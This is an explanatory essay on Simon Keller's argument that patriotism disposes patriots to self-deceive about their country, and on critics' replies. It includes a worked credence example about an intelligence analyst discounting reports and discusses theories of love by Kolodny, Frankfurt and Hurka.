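# Is Patriotism a Form of Bad Faith? Simon Keller's Argument and Its Critics

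## What are patriotism and bad faith?

Patriotism is love of one's own country, with a sense of belonging to it and a special concern for how it fares. Most philosophers who criticise it have asked whether that concern is fair to people who live elsewhere. In *Patriotism as bad faith*, Simon Keller (2005) raised a different objection, that the patriot's kind of attachment disposes her to deceive herself about what her country is like. He took the term "bad faith" from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who used it for the ways people hide things from themselves.

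### Love of country

In the first book-length philosophical study of patriotism (1993), Stephen Nathanson defined it by four features: special affection for one's own country, personal identification with it, special concern for its well-being, and willingness to make sacrifices for its good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) shortens the list to love, identification, and special concern. Special affection is the same as love, and sacrifice need not be listed separately because anyone who has a special concern for a thing will give something up for it. Concern has to stay because we would hardly call someone a patriot who professed to love a country but did not care what happened to it. Identification has to stay as well, because a country can be "one's own" in a very thin sense. If a woman inherits a passport from her grandfather but has never visited the place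 that issued it, that country is hers in law and perhaps in no other sense.

Patriotism is love of or loyalty to one's own country, combined with a sense of identification with it and special concern for its good. Because she identifies with her country, a patriot takes pride in things it did before she was born and feels shame at its crimes, if she admits that they happened. So a patriot need not admire her country. She may deplore what it has become and stay to bring it back to what she thinks it stands for.

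The definition includes no belief about the country's merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves such beliefs to a fuller account of patriotism, and Keller and his critics disagree about whether patriotism requires them. Keller thinks a patriot must judge her country to be good. Some of his critics think love, identification and concern are enough, and that a person can have all three while reserving judgment.

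### Patriotism and nationalism

Many people would like to blame nationalism for the faults of patriotism, but writers have distinguished the two in incompatible ways. In the nineteenth century, Lord Acton described nationality as a natural tie of race and patriotism as an awareness of moral duties. In the twentieth, Elie Kedourie took nationalism to be a worked-out doctrine and patriotism a mere sentiment. George Orwell thought nationalism was aggressive, a hunger for power and prestige, while patriotism was defensive, a devotion to a place and a way of life that one has no wish to impose on others. In everyday talk, people roughly follow Orwell and treat nationalism as excessive patriotism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, conveniently, people who use the words this way generally count themselves as patriots and others as nationalists.

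It is more useful to distinguish patriotism from nationalism by what the person loves. A patriot loves a country, while a nationalist, in the ethnic or cultural sense, loves a people with a common ancestry, history and culture. The two attitudes can be equally strong, and equally benign or nasty. People often have both, but they can have one without the other when a country contains several peoples or a people has no country. For example, a Flemish nationalist who wants Flanders to leave Belgium is not a Belgian patriot, even if he feels warmly about his neighbours.

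Keller adopted this distinction too, as did John Kleinig and Igor Primoratz, who wrote the 2015 debate book *The Ethics of Patriotism* with him. In a review of the book, Jill Hernandez doubted that the distinction could be maintained. She wrote that if she has obligations to Texas, she has them to its people and perhaps to the institutions they run, not to the land. That seems right, but it shows only that a country includes its people, not that a political community is an ethnic one. Because the distinction doesn't make either attitude good or bad, nobody can answer Keller simply by saying that the self-deceivers he has in mind are really nationalists.

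### Bad faith

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre describes bad faith as hiding an unwelcome truth from oneself or presenting a welcome falsehood to oneself as true. An ordinary liar knows he is deceiving someone, but according to Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff's *'A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis'* (2026), a person in bad faith conceals the truth from herself without knowing that she is concealing anything.

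Bad faith is easier to understand when compared with related ideas. Suppose an army has killed sixty civilians in a village, and a newspaper in the army's own country has printed good evidence of it.

A minister who has read the army's internal report and denies the killings in parliament is lying. He knows the truth and wants to hide it from other people. A teacher who tells her class that forty people died, because the best history she could find gives that number, has made an honest error, and she will correct it when someone shows her a better source. A farmer who has never heard of the village is merely ignorant; he has no belief about the killings.

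Now take a man who sees the headline, feels uneasy and turns the page, recalling that this newspaper has made mistakes before. By the evening he is sincerely telling his family that our soldiers do not do such things. He is in bad faith because what he would like to be true has influenced what he read and what he doubted, though he would be offended if anyone suggested it. His doubt is not absurd, since the newspaper may have made mistakes, but it shows his bad faith because he would never have raised it if the soldiers had been foreign.

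How people can deceive themselves is an old puzzle, because a liar must know the truth and his victim must not, and here they are the same person. Freud's answer was that one part of the mind hides things from another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-Paul Sartre*, Sartre objected that this only moves the puzzle, since the part that censors must know enough about the unwelcome thought to repress it, but not so much that the thought is no longer hidden. Sartre's own answer rests on a theory of consciousness that Keller's argument does not need. The newspaper reader could deceive himself by merely suspecting that the story was true while a wish he never examined shaped what he believed. He did not have to know it was true and then bury that knowledge.

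Sartre also used "bad faith" far more widely than Keller does. His best-known example is a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and too precise. The waiter wants the role to be his fixed nature, as though he did not choose it again each morning. He hides his own freedom from himself, and no ordinary evidence bears on that freedom. Sartre thought bad faith of this general kind was inevitable, and Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff argue that he did not consider good faith any better.

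A critic of patriotism cannot accept all of this. If everyone is in bad faith whatever they do, the charge is no objection to patriotism in particular. Keller needs a narrower and more familiar idea of bad faith as self-deception about particular matters of fact, which some people fall into and others avoid.

### Belief, evidence and taking sides

To believe something is to take it to be true. People are more sure of some things than of others, so philosophers also speak of credence, a degree of confidence expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that the army shelled a hospital thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false.

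Credences, or degrees of belief, make bias easier to see. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that a foreign army shelled a hospital. A witness then gives testimony that is three times as likely if the army did shell it as if it did not, and he correctly raises his credence to 0.75. When the accused army is his own, he again starts at 0.5, but he treats the same kind of testimony as only one and a half times as likely and raises his credence to 0.6. If he has no independent reason to trust the second witness less, the gap of 0.15 comes from his attachment. Philosophers use the term belief partiality for holding more favourable beliefs about something one is attached to than the evidence supports. A credence of 0.6 might be sensible for somebody who knew other things about the witness, but he is at fault for reaching it by discounting the testimony because the army is his own.

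Bad faith is a fault if evidentialism, the view that evidence alone settles what it is rational to believe, is correct. Suppose that a billionaire offers you a fortune for believing that the number of stars is even. You now have an excellent reason to want the belief, and perhaps to try to acquire it, but the offer is no evidence that the belief is true. An evidentialist thinks the same of the comfort, pride or solidarity that a belief about one's country might bring. She accepts favourable beliefs that the evidence supports. If the figures show that a country's hospitals are good, a patriot who has seen them can rationally believe it, as can anyone else who has.

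*Reframing Epistemic Partiality* calls this the classic view and contrasts it with the partialist view, that we sometimes ought to think better of our friends than the evidence permits. Defenders of patriotism can therefore deny that patriots believe more than the evidence supports, or accept that they do but deny that this is always wrong.

Partial belief is also different from partial action. Cathy Mason draws this distinction for friendship. Most of us give our friends special care and feel justified in doing so, but it is a further claim that a good friend thinks more highly of them than the evidence warrants. You can drive a friend to the airport without having any opinion about her talents. In *Against patriotism*, a chapter of his 2007 book, Keller gives an example of partial belief from sport. He admits that when an umpire rules against Geelong, his Australian football team, he will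 probably believe the ruling is wrong, even though the umpire is right on the scene and he is far away in the stands. Buying a ticket and cheering for Geelong are partial actions, while his belief about the ruling is a partial belief about a matter of fact.

People favour countries both in how they act and in what they believe. A government acts partially when it vaccinates its own citizens first, but it can do so without believing that they are healthier, braver or more deserving than people in neighbouring countries.

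### Two kinds of objection

The older and more common objection to patriotism concerns the acts it motivates. Leo Tolstoy described real patriotism, as opposed to the imaginary kind, as a preference for one's own people or state above all others and a wish to gain advantages for it that can come only at others' expense. He concluded elsewhere that the desire for the exclusive good of one's own people is the root of war, so whoever wants to abolish war must abolish patriotism. The American political theorist George Kateb made a related case in 2000. He argued that patriotism is above all a readiness to die and to kill for an abstraction. He considered a country an abstraction because it consists largely of doctored memories and imagined kinship.

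Defenders of patriotism can answer many of these objections. Special concern for compatriots need not exclude concern for others, just as a mother's care for her own children does not commit her to harming other people's. Nathanson and Marcia Baron defend moderate forms of patriotism, which allow people to favour their compatriots only within the limits of an impartial morality. Against Kateb, William Galston asked in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* (2008) why it should be admirable for parents to die for their children but irrational for citizens to die for their country. Kateb can answer that a child is a particular person whom the parent knows. A better reply to Kateb is probably that people have to imagine any community too large for all its members to meet, and that this does not make it unreal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this point from Benedict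 Anderson, who coined the phrase "imagined community". These replies do not answer the worry that patriotism makes wars easier to start.

Besides their moral complaint, Tolstoy and Kateb both objected to how patriots think. Tolstoy called patriotism stupid as a doctrine, because each people considers itself the best and they cannot all be right. His argument is too quick, since one can think well of a country without ranking it first. Kateb traced patriotism to "a state of mental confusion". Keller later gave this second objection a more careful form, which is the subject here.

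People can deceive themselves without treating others unfairly, and can treat others unfairly without deceiving themselves. A patriot might obey every limit that Nathanson would set and never wish a foreigner harm, yet keep up her affection by not looking closely at how her country acquired its territory. She treats everybody fairly but deceives herself. A cynical trade negotiator may press for a treaty knowing precisely how badly it will hurt a poorer country. A successful defence of moderate patriotism would therefore not weaken Keller's charge of bad faith.

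### The debate since 1984

Philosophers paid patriotism little attention until the 1980s. Keller gives much of the credit for the change to Alasdair MacIntyre's 1984 lecture at the University of Kansas, "Is Patriotism a Virtue?", which defended a loyalty that places some of the nation's projects beyond criticism. Keller told an interviewer in *The trouble with patriotism* (Sardoč and Keller, 2023) that few accepted MacIntyre's conclusions, but it was the kind of paper everyone wanted to answer. Baron and Nathanson published their moderate alternatives in 1989.

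Keller published his article in the journal *Ethics* in 2005. He returned to the argument in his 2007 book *The Limits of Loyalty* and debated it with the philosopher Keith Horton the same year. In the 2015 book with Kleinig and Primoratz, Kleinig maintained that patriotism can be a virtue when patriots are alert to how it goes wrong. Primoratz defended a patriotism concerned chiefly with the country's moral record, and Keller proposed replacing the whole attitude with good citizenship. By 2023 Keller thought the anti-patriots were winning. He argued that their opponents now either defended only narrow versions of patriotism or called for morality itself to be revised. In 2026 Anna Brinkerhoff returned to the question by comparing patriotism with friendship. She asked whether a good patriot should hold favourable beliefs about their country, as some accounts say a good friend should about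 a friend.

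## How does Keller argue that patriotism leads to bad faith?

Most people who call someone a patriot mean it as a compliment. In the chapter *What is patriotism?*, Keller (2009; print edition 2007) suspects that many politicians would rather be thought cowardly, selfish or corrupt than unpatriotic. He disagrees with what he takes to be the popular view, that patriotism is a virtue, something the ideal person would have.

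Keller's complaint about patriotism concerns what he calls loyalty in belief. By his definition, cited in *Truth and Loyalty* (Sleat, 2023), a person's loyalty to something shows itself in belief when it inclines her to hold or resist certain beliefs independently of the evidence. Such a belief may fit the evidence, but she would lean towards it even if it didn't. Keller thinks friendship often involves loyalty in belief too, but that it is more pervasive and does more damage in patriotism.

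### The argument in six steps

Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows.

1. A patriot's loyalty to her country is serious. She would make sacrifices for it, and she could not give it up lightly.
2. It is loyalty in the first instance. She is loyal to the country because it is hers, and not because it has qualities that another country might have to a higher degree.
3. It involves endorsement. She judges that her country has real merits that make it worthy of her loyalty.
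4. So she has a motive to find merits in her country whatever the evidence shows.
5. She cannot admit this motive to herself and remain a patriot.
6. So she is disposed to hide from herself where some of her beliefs about her country come from, and that is a disposition to bad faith.

The trouble comes from combining loyalty in the first instance with endorsement. The patriot's loyalty does not come from her country's merits, yet she thinks it needs them as justification. If the country turned out to lack them, she would still feel loyal but would have lost that justification. Keller also has to assume that people who badly want something to be true tend to interpret the evidence in its favour. Hardly anyone would dispute this as a rough generalisation.

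### A serious loyalty to what is one's own

Keller defines loyalty as taking something's side from a motive that meets three conditions, which John Kleinig quotes in his review of Keller's 2007 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The motive must be partly emotional, respond to the thing itself, and refer to a special relationship that the loyal person believes she has with it. A Kenyan who backs Kenya in a fishing dispute because it is her country is being loyal, whether or not Kenya has a good case, while a Swede who backs Kenya because it has the better case is not.

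To show that patriotism is loyalty in the first instance, Keller imagines a neighbouring country that has more of whatever the patriot admires in her own. Suppose a Dane says she loves Denmark for its honest courts and generous schools, then learns that Norway's courts are more honest and its schools more generous. If those qualities were the source of her loyalty, it ought to move to Norway. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its account of the argument, she stays loyal to Denmark because it is her country. She may sincerely admire its courts and schools, but her admiration doesn't explain why she is loyal to Denmark in particular.

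She might answer that she loves Denmark for something no neighbour could have, such as the rescue of its Jews in 1943. This makes Denmark harder to compare with its neighbours, but it does not help her much. A Brazilian who reads about the rescue may admire Denmark as much as she does without becoming a Danish patriot, and she would not transfer her loyalty to Brazil if she learned of a finer deed there.

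According to Kleinig's review, Keller argues that patriotism leads to bad faith in large part because we have little choice about which country is ours. Immigrants seem to be an exception. Galston, in Cato Unbound, described people who leave poor and violent countries for the United States and come to feel gratitude and affection towards it. Such an immigrant may have chosen the country after comparing it with others, so her loyalty is initially based on its merits. Keller's premise begins to apply to her if she stays loyal after another country comes to have greater merits.

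Football supporters, like patriots, are loyal in the first instance. Keller opens his chapter against patriotism with "Confessions" about how supporting Geelong affects his judgment. He admits that an umpire has wronged the other side only when he has to, and then he will probably add that Geelong was due a decision in its favour. If a fight breaks out, he is unlikely to blame a Geelong player. When people debate who was the greatest footballer in history, he argues for a Geelong player and sometimes gets the facts wrong. A friend may have to show him that the player kicked fewer goals than he claimed.

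These beliefs are biased, but Keller can list them in print and still go to the next match. Supporting a team is partly play. If someone asks why he doesn't follow a better side, he can say he has always followed Geelong, and nobody will think less of him. In his interview with Sardoč, Keller said that patriotism, if it must exist, should be ironic, something a person can turn off when things get serious. Most patriots do not hold their loyalty that way, and their friends would be puzzled if they turned it off when a war broke out.

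Seriousness matters because, as Callan (2011) points out in *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, someone who could drop a commitment without distress has little reason to deceive herself to keep it. He thinks Keller tacitly has weightier commitments in mind, which a person regards as higher or more honourable than her ordinary desires, so that abandoning one would feel like betraying what matters to her. Sleat makes a similar observation about self-deception in general. The stock examples are the spouse who cannot accept that a partner is cheating and the parent who refuses to believe that a child is a criminal. People never manage to believe many other convenient falsehoods, because too little is at stake.

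### Why the patriot needs her country to be good

Keller does not think that a daughter's love for her father leads to bad faith, though it is at least as serious as patriotism and is also love for what is her own. This is because she can love him while thinking rather little of him. She may know that he is lazy and has never kept a job for long. Proof that he was lazier still would not endanger her love, so she could consider it calmly.

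Callan explains the argument by imagining a son who wrongly believes that his love for his father is justified only if his father is better than other men in certain respects. The son would love his father anyway, but he does not realize this. When he hears that his father once cheated a business partner, he takes the news as a challenge to whether his love is justified, and doubting that it is feels like a betrayal. So he tends to play down bad reports about his father and make much of good ones.

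The son could recover by realising that he never needed his father to be excellent. Keller thinks the patriot cannot recover in this way, because she is right to suppose that patriotism requires a country with merits. In his view, that requirement is part of what patriotism is.

One reason to believe this is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a patriot asked why she loves her country is likely to take the question to be about what is so good about it, and to answer with its virtues and achievements. This is fairly weak evidence, since people tend to produce reasons when someone asks for them. Keller also appeals to how we use the word "patriot". For instance, he denies that the South African journalist Rian Malan was a patriot, although Malan cared deeply about a country he thought rotten. That appeal is stronger, but it may show only that a patriot cannot think her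 country worthless, not that she must think it admirable.

In *The Fragility of Patriotism*, Costa (2011) takes Keller to mean only merits that are significant and represent the country's core features, such as a certain kind of history, its values or its founding principles, so fine beaches would not be enough. In the 2015 debate book, Keller described the patriot as committed to "something special, stable, and valuable at the heart" of her country's identity (quoted in a review by David Archard). Such merits are hard to check because whether a country is decent at heart, unlike how many hospitals it has, depends on how one weighs several centuries of mixed evidence.

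### The motive she cannot admit

The patriot will be loyal whatever her country is like, and she thinks her loyalty requires it to be good. She therefore has a reason to believe it is good that has nothing to do with whether it is. She can also easily find true facts in its favour. In the Sardoč and Keller interview, Keller remarked that countries are big and complicated and that their histories contain some of the best and worst of what human beings can do. The patriot can keep a high opinion of her country largely by treating the favourable facts as typical and the others as lapses.

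Suppose a patriot admitted to herself, "I believe that our courts are fair because I love this country and would be miserable if they weren't." To endorse a country, she has to think that her beliefs about its virtues rest on sound standards and an unbiased look at its record. If she knows that a belief comes from her loyalty, she cannot also cite it to show that the country deserves her loyalty.

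A patriot can easily admit, though, that she would like her country's courts to be fair. A judge who knows that he likes one of the parties can take extra care over the other party's evidence, and she could take the same care over what her country's critics say. But she cannot admit that she believes in the courts only because she wants to and still endorse her country on the strength of them. Keller is right that she would have to hide the source of a belief that came from her loyalty. It does not follow that her loyalty must produce such beliefs. Whether it does depends on how strongly it motivates them and how well she guards against its influence.

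Hiding the source need not be deliberate. Sleat draws on research into motivated reasoning, in which people unconsciously fit their assessment of facts to some goal other than the truth. The research covers, for example, persistent disagreements between American Democrats and Republicans about whether humans are changing the climate and whether more people are murdered where the law lets citizens carry guns. The findings support Keller's assumption that loyalty can distort judgment. But these researchers identify the goal as protecting one's standing in a group, whereas Keller's patriot is protecting her own sense that her love is deserved, which she would want to do even if nobody else knew what she believed.

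Being clever or well informed does not protect a patriot from bad faith. Callan quotes Fussell's account of young American infantrymen in the Second World War, who typically believed that their country built the best tanks. Only the brightest and boldest noticed that the German tanks seriously outgunned theirs, and they then had to rationalise the fact away in front of the others. They were in bad faith if they came to believe their own excuses, but not if they were only keeping up a front out of tact. Their less observant comrades were not in bad faith either, because they had made an honest mistake.

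### The patriotic dissident

Keller thinks that a patriotic dissident who marches against her government and knows the worst about its army has the same disposition as the patriot who cheers the army on. Callan explains why. A patriotic dissident criticises her country in the name of something good in it. If she says that torture betrays what the country stands for, her criticism depends on the country standing for something that torture betrays. Evidence that it never did would threaten both her patriotism and the basis of her criticism.

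A woman might campaign against the torture of prisoners under the slogan "This is not who we are". A historian tells her that the army tortured prisoners in each of its last five wars, and that the founders she likes to quote approved of it. She can use some of this evidence in her campaign, but taken together it suggests that her slogan is false. She may reply that the country's real character lies in its ideals and that the five wars were departures from them. In the Sardoč and Keller exchange, Keller says that patriots often deal with terrible crimes in this way, by deciding that the crimes do not represent the country's true nature. The campaigner might say this to demand an inquiry and a general might say it to stop one, but both rely on a belief about the nation's character that they would rather not test.

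The charge seems weaker against her than against the general. She can condemn torture simply because it is wrong, without relying on any view of her country's character. The historian's findings then don't affect her case, though she would have to give up a slogan and perhaps her patriotism. She also has no motive to think well of the present government, and may be too ready to believe bad things about it. If she deceives herself, it is more likely to be about the founders or the national character than about current events.

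### What exactly does Keller claim?

Keller claims that patriots have a disposition to bad faith. A glass is fragile even if it is never dropped, and a patriot can likewise be disposed to deceive herself even if she never meets the evidence that would make her do it. Keller probably chose the word "disposition" deliberately, since his 2005 article cites papers by David Lewis and Michael Fara on the metaphysics of dispositions. In his 2007 book, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he called a patriot's tendency towards bad faith "inevitable, or almost inevitable". This is weaker than saying that every patriot deceives herself, since a person can sometimes resist a tendency, but critics dispute even this.

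Keller's argument applies even to patriots who do not think their country is the best. A Dane can concede that Norway does better on every count and still need Denmark to be good enough to deserve her loyalty. In the 2023 Sardoč and Keller interview, he went further and said that a patriot must imagine her country to be more than any real country could be. That claim is harder to defend, because many people who call themselves patriots have modest opinions of their countries. The original argument holds even if a patriot's opinion is modest, provided that she needs to keep believing it.

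The argument also does not imply that a patriot's beliefs are false. A woman who believes that her country's courts are fair because she could not bear to think otherwise may be right about the courts, but she is wrong about why she believes it. She may also accept much unwelcome evidence, about a corrupt minister or even a massacre, as long as she can still believe that the country is fundamentally sound.

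Towards the end of his 2005 article, Keller acknowledges that one could consistently defend patriotism for its instrumental value. His target is patriotism as "a character trait that the ideal person would possess", where the ideal person forms justified beliefs and acts on them. Galston quotes the article on both points in Cato Unbound, and his own defence of patriotism is partly instrumental. He argues that people can treat each other morally only if a government keeps them safe, so the traits that help it do so are justified as civic virtues. He and Keller could both be right, since a trait can be useful to a country and still be a flaw in the person who has it.

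### An illustration: who fired first?

In a hypothetical case, two armies exchange fire at a border post, and a minister asks an intelligence analyst whether their side fired first. From what she knows of the two armies, the analyst starts with a credence of 80% that it did not, or odds of 4 to 1. Three reports then arrive that her side did fire first. Each such report is twice as likely if her side fired first as if it did not. The reports are independent, meaning that none copies another or shares its sources of error.

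To update honestly, she doubles the second number in her odds for each report. The odds go from 4:1 to 4:2, then 4:4, then 4:8. The chance that her army did not fire first is now 4 in 12, or one third.

Suppose instead that she treats each report as only 1.2 times as likely if her army fired first. Three such reports multiply the second number in her odds by 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.728. Her odds are then 4 to 1.728, so she remains about 70% confident that her army did not fire first.

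| Reports read | Honest odds | Honest credence in her army's innocence | Discounted odds | Discounted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 4 to 2 | 67% | 4 to 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 | 4 to 4 | 50% | 4 to 1.44 | 74% |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 33% | 4 to 1.728 | 70% |

Each discount looks reasonable on its own. The first report comes from a villager who saw the flashes at night from two kilometres away, the second is a radio intercept from an allied service that has made mistakes before, and the third is a sound recording whose clock may have been a few seconds slow. Any competent analyst would raise these doubts. The adjustments are also small. A villager might blame the analyst's army 60 times in 100 if it had fired first and 30 times in 100 if it had not, so his report is twice as likely if it fired first. If she supposes instead that he would blame it wrongly 50 times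 in 100, the ratio falls to 1.2. After one report she is ten points too confident that her army did not fire first, and few supervisors would question that.

Her mistake is to count the doubts twice. The report is worth a factor of only 2, rather than much more, because it was dark and the villager was far away. She then marks it down again for those reasons, and makes the same mistake with the other two. All three errors favour her own side, so a gap of ten points grows to more than 36.

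Every report lowers her confidence, but it would take eight like these to bring her below even odds, whereas an honest analyst would need only three.

Her final figure does not prove bad faith either, because what matters is how she reached it. If all three reports had come from the same villager, they would have counted as only one, and the right estimate would have been 67%, close to hers. We could test her reasoning by giving her the same three reports about the foreign army, with the same starting odds. If she now goes straight to one third and never mentions the darkness or the clock, she probably discounted the original reports out of loyalty.

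Costa warns against making the accusation too quickly. People, including scientists, often reasonably interpret new data in the light of what they already believe. Costa would reserve the charge for those who do this so much that almost nothing could change their views. By that standard the analyst might not be in bad faith, since eight reports would change her mind. But her starting odds of 4 to 1 already gave her earlier beliefs their due weight, so those beliefs do not entitle her to discount each report for disagreeing with them. If she would not discount reports about the foreign army in this way, she fits Keller's description even though she can still be persuaded, and even though she would sincerely tell the minister that she had judged each report on its merits.

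## Can one love a country without judging it good?

The analyst who played down three reports about her own army might love her country simply because it is hers. The reports could then upset her, but they could not show that her love was undeserved, so she would have no need to resist them for that reason. Keller's explanation applies to her only if patriotism requires her to endorse her country, as he thinks it does. This premise is easy to doubt, because people love so much else without judging its merit.

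### "This is my home"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a patriot could tell Keller her loyalty has nothing to do with her country's achievements. She could say that it is her country and her home, and that she needs no further reason to care how it fares. Her attachment would then be non-evaluative, meaning that it does not depend on any judgment of the country's merits. She may still have opinions about those merits, just as a man can think his home town has a fine market and a dreadful council, and still love the town if the market closes.

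Callan distinguishes two ways in which a loyalty can be groundless. It is groundless as a motive if no deeper desire explains it. A son's loyalty to his father, for instance, may simply be part of loving him, rather than come from a craving for the esteem of older men. The son's loyalty is also groundless in its justification if the best justification for it is that this man is his father. Keller thinks a son's loyalty can properly be groundless in both ways, but a patriot's only as a motive. The patriot who says "this is my home" claims that her loyalty, like the son's, is properly groundless in both ways.

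In a 2007 collection edited by Igor Primoratz and Aleksandar Pavković, Keith Horton and Keller debated whether patriotism is necessarily a form of bad faith. To show that it isn't, a critic needs only one recognisable kind of patriot who doesn't need to judge whether her country is good. Keller called his response *How Patriots Think, and Why It Matters* (2008). A claim about how patriots generally think allows a few exceptions, but it has to be true of most of the people we call patriots.

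A country's merits cannot be a patriot's only reason for loyalty to it. In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984), MacIntyre discussed American politicians who said that the United States deserved allegiance because it championed freedom against communism. He did not count this as patriotism, because it would give a Bolivian just as good a reason to support the United States. He still thought merits were relevant. In his account, patriots value their nation's achievements as achievements, but do not value similar achievements elsewhere in the same way. This is close to Keller's view. *Friends and Fellow Citizens* (2020), a chapter in a handbook of patriotism, instead defines a patriot as someone who regards herself as having special obligations to her fellow citizens because they are her fellow citizens. This definition does not mention the country's merits, so not all philosophers take the word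 "patriot" to imply endorsement of the country. The chapter goes on to discuss what could ground such obligations.

### Love as valuing a relationship

Philosophers have long argued over whether love between people must be based on the loved person's merits. Wong writes in *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* that any theory must explain both why people fall in love for various reasons and why their love need not change when those reasons do. The idea that we love people for their qualities can explain why a man fell for a witty woman, but not why he stays after a stroke has taken her wit, or why he doesn't leave when he meets somebody wittier. Similarly, the idea that we love a country for its qualities can't explain why a Dane stays loyal to Denmark after learning that Norway has better courts.

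Niko Kolodny proposed in 2003 that "one's reason for loving a person is one's relationship to her" (quoted in the 2007 blog post *On "Love as Valuing a Relationship"*). In his theory, love involves valuing both the relationship and the person. A daughter values her relationship with her father as a source of reasons in its own right. She also values her father for his own sake, and it is appropriate for her in particular to do so because he is her father, so she need not think he is better than other men.

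A Dane could give her history with Denmark as her reason for loving it. She was born there, learned to read there, and has voted and paid taxes there for thirty years. She has no such history with Norway, however good its courts are. This reply improves on the claim that she needs no reason, because it identifies one.

According to the blog post, Kolodny's thesis has a "bootstrapping" problem as an account of what love is, but not as an account of love's reasons. Roughly, the problem is that two people would already need a loving relationship before love could respond to it. Patriots avoid this problem more easily than new couples do, since a child has years of dealings with her country before she feels anything about it.

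However, not every relationship is worth valuing. A debtor has a relationship with his creditor and a prisoner has one with his guard, but neither relationship gives a reason for love. According to Brewer-Davis, Kolodny uses shared history to distinguish the relationships that justify partiality from the rest, but does not explain why shared history matters. Her own explanation appeals to the influence two people have on each other. This is awkward for patriots, because their country has shaped their language and many of their beliefs, while they have hardly affected it.

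Whether the relationship is worth valuing can also depend on what the country is like. In 1975 a white South African's relationship to his country included a vote that the law denied to most of the people around him. If he valued his citizenship for its own sake, evidence about how it worked would bear on whether he should. So Kolodny's theory does not wholly avoid judgments of merit. It replaces a judgment about the country with a judgment about one's life in it, which historical evidence is usually less likely to overturn, because a person can have had a good life in a mediocre country.

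### Love as a commitment of the will

In Harry Frankfurt's theory, people can love something without judging it good. To love something is to care about its good for its own sake, to identify with its interests, and to be unable simply to decide to stop. Frankfurt thought people could love a country in this way as well as a person. Bagley, in *Loving Someone in Particular*, considers the essay "On Caring", from a 1999 collection, the theory's signature statement and a 2006 book its most refined one.

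Frankfurt thought that things often become valuable to us because we love them, though we tend to suppose that we love them because we see their value. His example was his own children. He had not compared them with other children and found them superior, and he said he would go on loving them even if they turned out to be wicked, though he might then regret loving them.

This kind of value does not depend on a good opinion of the country, even a hidden one. If a Moldovan loves Moldova as Frankfurt describes, a failed harvest there matters to her in a way that one in Laos does not. She can feel this while believing that Moldova is badly governed and that Laos is more beautiful. No discovery about Moldova could show that her love was mistaken, because it was never based on a belief about the country.

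One objection to the view that love has no reasons is that it seems to put love beyond criticism. Bagley rejects such views in a survey of recent theories, *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, because they cannot account for cases in which love is irrational. Suppose a man still loves a country that expelled his parents and would expel him too. Frankfurt can say that this love is bad for the man, or that he has reason to wish he were rid of it, but many people would want to say that something is wrong with the love itself.

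Another objection appeals to identification, which philosophers commonly use to explain why love goes deeper than liking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love. The entry quotes Martha Nussbaum, who says that choosing between two potential loves can feel like choosing a way of life and dedicating oneself to certain values. If loving a country were like this, it would involve some evaluation. But hardly anyone chooses a country by comparing ways of life. Most people identify with theirs before they are old enough to compare it with anything.

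Frankfurt's patriot could still deceive herself. Parents who have never assessed their children's merits may refuse to believe that a son is a thief because they want him to be honest. Someone who identifies with her country will likewise hope that it never massacred anyone, and that hope may affect how she reads the evidence. But she can admit to the hope and still love her country, whereas Keller's patriot cannot admit that her loyalty produced the beliefs she uses to justify it. A patriot whose love doesn't depend on judging her country good therefore has no need to hide anything from herself, though she is still prone to ordinary wishful thinking, which people can sometimes catch and correct.

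### A history of doing good together

Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether caring more about one's own nation is like caring more about one's family, which most of us think right, or like caring more about one's race, which most of us condemn. The answer depends on which relations justify partiality and how far members of a nation share those relations. Hurka argues that a shared history of doing good can justify partiality.

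Hurka wrote about nations, but his idea seems to suit countries at least as well. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan lists things that may bind a nation together, including territory, ethnic origins, language, religious belief and commitment to certain political institutions. Having the same ancestors is not something people do together, but citizens run courts and hospitals together whatever their ancestry.

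When Keller compares neighbouring countries, he assumes that a loyalty based on merits would move to whichever country had more of them. On Hurka's view it need not, because the loyalty is based on good that the citizens did together. Suppose the citizens of a country set up a public health service in the 1960s and have paid for it ever since. They have done one another a great deal of good. If the country next door has a better health service, they had no part in building it, so it gives them no similar reason to favour the people there.

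Of the three theories, Hurka's depends most openly on merit. Two men who served together in a death squad share a history, but it should not make them favour each other. A patriot who relies on Hurka therefore needs her country's past to contain enough good. If she would love the country whatever its past contained, she has a motive to read its history kindly, and Keller's problem returns. Hurka requires less of a country than Keller's patriot believes of hers, since decades of useful but unremarkable cooperation might be enough. In his review of *The Limits of Loyalty*, John Kleinig defends patriotism on similar terms. He argues that we can flourish largely because stable political communities and rich cultural traditions exist, and that this may justify citizens' attachment to the country of their birth. He accepts that it may not do so under an oppressive regime, so his justification also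 depends on what the country is like.

### Rian Malan's South Africa

Keller's own test case is Rian Malan, an Afrikaner journalist whose book *My Traitor's Heart* (1990) is mostly about the last two decades of apartheid. In a passage that Callan quotes, Keller says Malan has come to see his country as cruel, paranoid and violent, with a national project that is "rotten to the core". Malan's distaste for South Africa sometimes looks very much like hatred, but he is deeply concerned about it, as he is about no other country. Keller allows that Malan might love South Africa, but thinks it would be odd to call him a patriot, and remarks that the book would not have been called *My Patriotic Heart*.

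So Keller accepts that a person may love a country without judging it good. He denies only that such a person is a patriot.

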